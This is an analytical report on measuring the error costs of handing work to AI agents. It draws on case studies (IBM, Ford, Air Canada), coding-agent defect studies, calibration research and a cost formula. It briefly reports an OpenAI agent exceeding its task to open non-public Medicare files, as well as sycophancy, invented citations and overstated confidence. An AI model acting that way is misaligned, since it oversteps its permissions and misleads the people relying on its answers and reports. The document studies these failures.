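IBM's admirers usually quote a figure of 94%. Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* gives it as the share of simple, routine tasks that AskHR had automated. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* calls it a "containment rate" for common questions, which usually means the share of conversations that end without going to a person. This does not measure accuracy, because a conversation is contained even if AskHR gives an employee the wrong rule on sick pay and she believes it. If employees asked 1,000 questions and AskHR handled 940 of them but got 5% of those wrong, all 47 wrong answers would count as successes.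 Passing a doubtful question to a person would lower the rate, so scoring a system on containment encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Lester also mentions reaching "90% compliance" by dividing the personnel content into separate domains, each with its own language model, but he does not define "compliance". If it means that one answer in ten departed from IBM's policies, that is a high error rate for questions about pay. He says that only half of IBM's 7,000 policies were initially in a form that a language model could use, which is a latent condition of the kind Reason describes.

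The best-known measured gain in customer service comes from AI assisting people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human support agents whose company gave them a language model that suggested replies. With the suggestions, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, but the most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The study did not test the model answering customers alone.

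### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford had been relying more on AI in design and manufacturing and was disappointed by the results. In *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, Jacobs quotes Ford vice president Charles Poon as saying the company had "mistakenly" expected AI and adjusted design requirements to produce a high-quality car. Experienced engineers had left, and much of what they knew had never been written down, so it was missing from the systems' training data. Bainbridge had raised the same concern about automated plants.

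Jacobs says Ford brought back or promoted 350 engineers, though headlines said it rehired them all. Financial Express' *AI no match for engineers?*, citing Bloomberg, says the hiring took three years and included people from suppliers. IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* claims that Ford had sacked hundreds of engineers in favour of AI, but it quotes nobody at Ford saying so. CNBC figures cited by Financial Express show about 5,300 fewer salaried employees than in 2020, but not how many of those people AI replaced, if any.

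None of these reports describes a language model. The only system they describe in any detail is about 900 cameras in Ford's factories that look for defects. Like the breast screening software, the cameras can miss things, but their errors do not include hallucination or sycophancy.

Ford came first in the research firm J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years, according to *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026). IBTimes UK reports that Ford had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than before. The rehired engineers may deserve much of the credit, but Ford also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests. Its quality improved while it was using more AI for some tasks and adding experienced people for others.

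### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies keep better records than most offices. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request. If a reviewer accepts the change, the company merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, somebody can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, and the data run to April 2026, two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

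Some of that rise may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 33 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is (33/20) / (22/20) = 1.5, or a 50% increase. The study's main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods put the average increase at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

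Quality held up on the measures the company had. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call a slight decline, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

### What reverts miss

If output doubles and the revert rate stays flat, the number of reverts also doubles. The increase at this company was smaller: reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The figures therefore exclude security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works but will be hard to modify next year.

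Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. This is mildly reassuring, but many faults take longer than two weeks to surface, and someone else may fix them.

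Meanwhile, people reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

These percentages don't reflect the growth in the company's total volume, which had risen to 310 pull requests for every 100 before. People commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. If fewer people read the code, fewer errors may come to light, which could also keep the revert rate flat. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

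### Defects in AI-written code

Public code allows a direct comparison between AI and human authors. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
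| Human | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, and in opposite directions. Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into a program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The figure for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's, so there was more code in which such patterns could appear.

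The comparison in the table is rough. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from those projects. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the difficult ones for themselves. All five products have changed a lot since July 2025.

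In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from projects written in Python, and looked for bugs instead of reverts. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

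Both studies count defects only in accepted code, so their results reflect both the agents and the people who filtered their work. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew on, reviewers had rejected 2,135 of 9,428 agent pull requests, or 23%.

Acceptance is also a weak test of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. It found that the fixes introduced new problems, mostly signs of poor design. Bugs were rarer but often severe. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which traced problems in about 302,600 AI-written changes, concludes that such code creates hidden maintenance work.

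On this evidence, agent-written code that passes review is not clearly more defective than human code, and the choice of AI product matters more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Nobody has shown that this holds for code that no person reads, which is a growing share of the code at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Incidents that reached the news

de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, started from failures. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports from 2013 to 2025, and analysed them in four steps:

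1. GPT-5 picked out 286 incidents that had happened at work. In 214 of these, AI was doing a task on the researchers' list, such as gathering legal research.
2. The researchers asked 202 workers and 197 developers how an AI system should behave in each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative.
3. The model read the news reports and judged whether the system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened otherwise.
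4. The researchers compared the workers' preferences with the developers'.

By this method, 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) arose from a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted. The researchers counted a task once for each incident it appeared in. The system was too basic when workers wanted precision in 58.8% of the mismatch cases, too simple when they wanted insight in 26.9%, and too general when they wanted something personal in 24.1%. A case could fall into more than one category.

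Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers decided whom to fire largely on the basis of punctuality, and it penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic and weather. Its decisions were fast and final, whereas personnel staff in the survey wanted systems for such work to provide explanations for their decisions. No single design choice here looks like a serious mistake, but people lost their jobs because of the combination.

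The 84% figure needs careful reading because calling a system "basic" when the worker wanted it "precise" comes close to saying that it made an error, and most incidents involve an error of some kind. The researchers also attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers, but they surveyed developers in general, who had not necessarily built the systems in the news. They checked the model's judgements against two people's and found good agreement, but for two of the three judgements this came only after revising the instructions and retesting on the same 100 incidents.

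Incidents with systems that acted too fast became less common, while those with systems that made things up increased after 2022, when generative AI spread. In law, where the share of mismatches was highest at 97%, the usual problem was invented references. Sycophancy, where a system puts politeness ahead of honesty, accounts for only 0.4% of the cases. The researchers suggest that such failures may not be newsworthy and take time to surface. A manager who insists on a wrong total has no reason to complain when an AI agent approves it.

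### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who pays when a customer relies on a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said the discount could not be claimed after travel.

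Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

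The decision does not bind other courts. It also does not show that a language model was involved, since the conversation took place in November 2022 and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. But the airline bore the cost of using the system, as did the lawyers fined for invented cases and Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee.

The same question will arise when agents go beyond their assigned task. An OpenAI agent did this in June 2026, when it opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

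### Why public cases cannot give an error rate

Newspapers report failures, and an AI failure is often more newsworthy than a clerk's. Suppose that AI systems and clerks each make 100 serious errors, and newspapers report ten of the AI errors but only one of the clerks'. A reader who counted articles would conclude that AI was ten times as dangerous. Newspapers also don't report the typing errors that no longer happen because software has taken over the typing.

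Other biases make AI look better. Companies have little reason to publicise errors they discover themselves, and staff often fix errors without telling anyone. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues cite research that calls this "patchwork", the extra work people do to cover the gap between what an AI system was supposed to do and what it did. A company that counted only the errors that reached customers would miss those its employees had fixed, and so overestimate the system's accuracy.

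Commonwealth Bank, IBM and Ford have not published how often people made errors in the same work before the companies introduced AI. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because without that figure even a carefully measured error rate for the new system would not show whether the change had reduced errors.

Companies that sell AI or advise on it produce much of the published evidence, including the BCG study of managers reviewing an "AI employee". IBM reports a 40% fall in the personnel department's operating costs on pages that promote the product behind AskHR, but gives no figure for wrong answers. Surveys by such companies have a further weakness, because the managers who answer them may have chosen the system themselves and may never have seen its silent errors. The study by He and colleagues is more credible because the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.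 However, the researchers describe the setting as unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

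## When does handing over a task lower the total cost of error?

A company that counts its errors before and after bringing in an AI agent still has to decide whether 200 small errors are worse than 100 larger ones. A short formula helps with this and shows which figures to collect.

### The cost of an uncaught error

The expected cost of error for one item of work, such as an invoice, is:

p(1 − d)c + k

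- *p* is the error rate.
- *d* is the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm.
- *c* is the average cost of an uncaught error.
- *k* is the cost of checking one item.

With H for the person and A for the AI, handing over the task lowers the cost of error when:

p_A(1 − d_A)c_A + k_A < p_H(1 − d_H)c_H + k_H

If checking costs the same either way, this becomes:

p_A / p_H < (1 − d_H)c_H / [(1 − d_A)c_A]

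The left side compares how often the two make errors. The right side gets smaller if the AI's errors are harder to catch or do more damage, so the AI then needs a bigger lead in accuracy. The figures below are only illustrative and leave out the cost of checking:

| Who does the work | Error rate | Share caught | Cost of an uncaught error | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 2% | 60% | 200 | 1.60 |
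| AI, errors as costly as the clerk's | 1% | 30% | 200 | 1.40 |
| AI, costlier errors | 1% | 30% | 500 | 3.50 |

In the second row, the AI makes half as many errors as the clerk but lowers the cost by only an eighth, because reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In the third row, the AI again makes half as many errors, but the loss is more than twice the clerk's. The AI stops being cheaper once its uncaught errors cost more than about 229 each. If they cost 500 each, reviewers would have to catch 68% of the AI's errors for it to match the clerk.

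Checking an item is worthwhile only if *pdc*, the average loss the check prevents, is greater than *k*, the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs 1 per invoice and catches 60% of errors, each of which would cost 500. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the check prevents an average loss of 3 per invoice. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the check prevents an average loss of 0.30, which is less than it costs. A company may therefore sensibly stop checking every invoice as its agent improves, and the remaining errors will go through.

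### When errors arrive together

Two processes with the same average number of errors can carry very different risks. Suppose an office processes 10,000 invoices with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, it will make about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it will rarely make more than 120. Now suppose the only source of error is a shared fault, such as a misread tax rule, that has a 1% chance of making every invoice wrong. The average is still 100 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

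For *n* invoices whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the standard deviation is:

√( n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 10 to about 100. This matters because a company can set money aside for 100 bad payments, but 10,000 might bankrupt it. The risk can also extend beyond one company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 argument that institutions using the same model will make the same errors.

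Correlation also reduces the benefit of asking several agents. By the same reasoning, *n* agents with an average correlation of *ρ* are worth *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4. In its simulated market, ten agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone.

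On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to find and correct. If it affects 5% of invoices, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty invoice. Once someone finds the fault, the company can correct the agent's instructions and rerun the whole batch, whereas a clerk's separate mistakes have to be found one at a time. If the office pays 500 invoices a day and discovers the fault after the first day, it has 500 bad payments to recover instead of 10,000. But the sample helps only if the reviewer recognises the error. If she catches 30% of the faulty invoices she reads, the chance that the sample exposes the fault falls to about 60%.

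### Passing on the doubtful cases

A company can hand over only some of the items. The system handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to people, much as the Swedish screening trial sent only high-risk X-rays to two radiologists. The standard rule for choosing which cases to pass on is Chow's rule. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970.

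Let *q* be the probability that the system's best answer is right, and *h* the cost of passing the case to a person. Acting on the answer costs (1 − *q*)*c* on average, so the system should act only when:

q > 1 − h/c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining to decide a case costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system should decide only when it is more than 80% sure of its answer. If a review costs 5 and an uncaught error costs 500, the threshold is 99%. Kalai and colleagues' proposed penalties for wrong answers in tests follow the same logic.

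The cost of passing on a case should include the reviewer's own errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) counts both the reviewer's time and the loss that remains after review. If a review costs 5 and still leaves a 1% chance of an error costing 500, the full cost is 10 and the threshold falls to 98%. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents before companies deploy them, argues that the share of cases an agent passes on does not show whether the arrangement is acceptable, because it does not measure what happens to those cases.

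*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight models from 2024 on a test of factual questions, with each wrong answer cancelling out a right one. All eight scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering none of the questions.

Chow's rule works only if *q* is accurate. Suppose an agent states 99.5% confidence on a group of invoices but gets only 90% of them right. The office will pay them all without review, and errors will cost an average of 50 per invoice, when a review would have cost 5. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probabilities were significantly wrong.

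### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

The simplest way to estimate *q* is to ask the model how sure it is. Four studies from 2026 compared the answers with what happened:

- Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2025 or earlier.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI companies.
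- Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate whether finished code, written by an agent on the same model, solved a programming task.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of solving 87 open problems in mathematics, and then had it try.

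| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven older models, six sets of questions | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answers with confidence of 90 or above | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, finished code | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, finished code | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished code | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open problems | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Confidence exceeded success in every row. The gap in the last row is partly a selection effect. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of success, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated.

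Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. This pattern suits partial handover poorly, because an invoice agent with the same tendency would send easy invoices to the clerk and keep some of the hard ones.

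Some models do much better than others. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. The score was the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and scored 0.105. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

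Confidence that is too high can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 23.5% of the problems where its stated confidence was 75% or above (4 of 17), compared with 7.1% of the others. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence helped to rank cases but needed correction before it could be used as a probability. A company can make that correction from past cases. If invoices marked 98% were right 83% of the time, it can treat a 98% rating as an 83% chance of being right.

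Correcting a model's confidence scores does not help if the scores don't distinguish its good work from its bad. After such a correction, the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence and its success fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But correct code had received higher confidence than incorrect code only 58% of the time, barely better than chance, and the correction cannot change the order of the scores. Most corrected scores would be near the overall success rate of 35%, so an office that reviews all work scored below 99% would have to review nearly everything.

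Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show the same problem in a small model. Its stated confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average, but it took only eight different values across 10,705 answers and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A simple program that read the model's internal activity distinguished them far better. At one setting, it accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. However, nearly all the questions had their answer in a supplied passage, and companies that rent a model usually cannot see its internal activity.

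Handing over part of a task can reduce error when the model's confidence helps predict which of its answers are wrong. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 7.31% of 1,218 test items wrong, but only 2.56% of the 80% it was most confident about. About 64 of its 89 errors were therefore among the 243 items it would pass to a person. If that person corrected 60% of those errors, about 4.2% of all answers would still be wrong.

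### Records, citations and long edits

The table applies the cost formula to three tasks. The 38% comes from DELEGATE-52, the document-editing test described earlier. The other figures are illustrative, though the 50% for the quick citation check is based on LawDistrict's finding that about half of the citation errors in court filings were invented cases.

| Task and check | Error rate | Share caught | Cost of an uncaught error | Cost of checking | Total per item |
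|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk copies a record, automatic check | 1% | 95% | 200 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| AI copies a record, automatic check | 0.5% | 95% | 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lawyer finds and reads a case, no further check | 1% | 0% | 5,000 | 0 | 50 |
| AI cites a case, someone checks that it exists | 5% | 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 127 |
| AI cites a case, someone reads it | 5% | 95% | 5,000 | 30 | 42.50 |
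| AI edits a document 20 times, no check | 38% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 190 |
| AI edits a document 20 times, someone compares it with the original | 38% | 80% | 500 | 20 | 58 |

**Copying records** is the best task to hand over to AI. A program that looks up each order number in the company's files costs almost nothing and works the same way whether a clerk or the AI entered the number, so the one with the lower error rate is the better choice. However, the program misses a wrong number that belongs to another real order. If such errors reduced the share of the AI's errors caught from 95% to below 90%, the clerk would be cheaper.

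*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper, recommends choosing the confidence threshold on one set of documents and testing it on another. If no threshold keeps both losses and the amount of review within the company's limits, the system should not work alone. The company should also not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

In the table, the AI beats the lawyer at **legal research** only if someone checks its work by reading each case. The company therefore saves the time spent searching but not the time spent reading, which makes this closer to assisting the lawyer than replacing them.

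A model's stated confidence cannot yet replace the reading. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick out a court's holding (the legal point it decided) from a list of options. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Discarding answers below 90% confidence greatly reduced the wrong picks, but a firm can find a suitable threshold only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

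**Long unsupervised editing** is the worst of the three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, seriously damaged the document in 38% of runs. A clerk would have to seriously damage more than a third of the documents to do as much harm as the unchecked AI.

Automatic checking is also difficult here. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how closely the edited documents matched the originals, its scores agreed only moderately with those of their purpose-built programs. Documents scored lower the more they were edited, and after 100 edits, those edited by GPT-5.4 scored below 60 out of 100 and were still falling. A company could limit the loss by saving a copy before each edit and comparing it with the edited version while the change is still small.

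### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out who pays for an error. Suppose an agent's errors cost 1.90 more per invoice than the clerk's, but the agent saves 3.00 in wages. The company gains 1.10 per invoice if it pays for the extra errors and 3.00 if its customers do, so it has less reason to prevent errors that other people pay for.

The same conflict can arise between a worker and her employer. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to her and 26 more to her employer. If the task takes effort worth 2.5 to her, she gains 1.1 on average by handing it over unchecked, because she saves that effort and loses only 1.4 from worse results. Her employer loses 2.6 from worse results and recovers only 0.75,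 because saving her effort is worth 30% as much to it as to her. Her gain also grows in proportion to the number of tasks she hands over, so her best choice is normally to hand over all of them or none. Two workers who differ only slightly in their skill at checking can therefore make opposite choices.

The formula also uses a fixed share of errors caught, but reviewers may lose skill when they stop doing the work. In the first table, the cost of error was 1.40 for the AI and 1.60 for the clerk. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 30% to 15%, the AI's cost would rise to 1.70. A company that compared the two only in the first month would miss this increase.

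Finally, companies tend to do more of a task when it becomes cheaper. If the clerk handled 10,000 items at an error cost of 1.60 each, the total was 16,000. If the AI's error cost is 1.40 per item but the company now gives it 20,000 items, the total rises to 28,000. Some of the extra work may be worth more than the errors it brings, but the company can tell only if it tracks total losses as well as the error rate.
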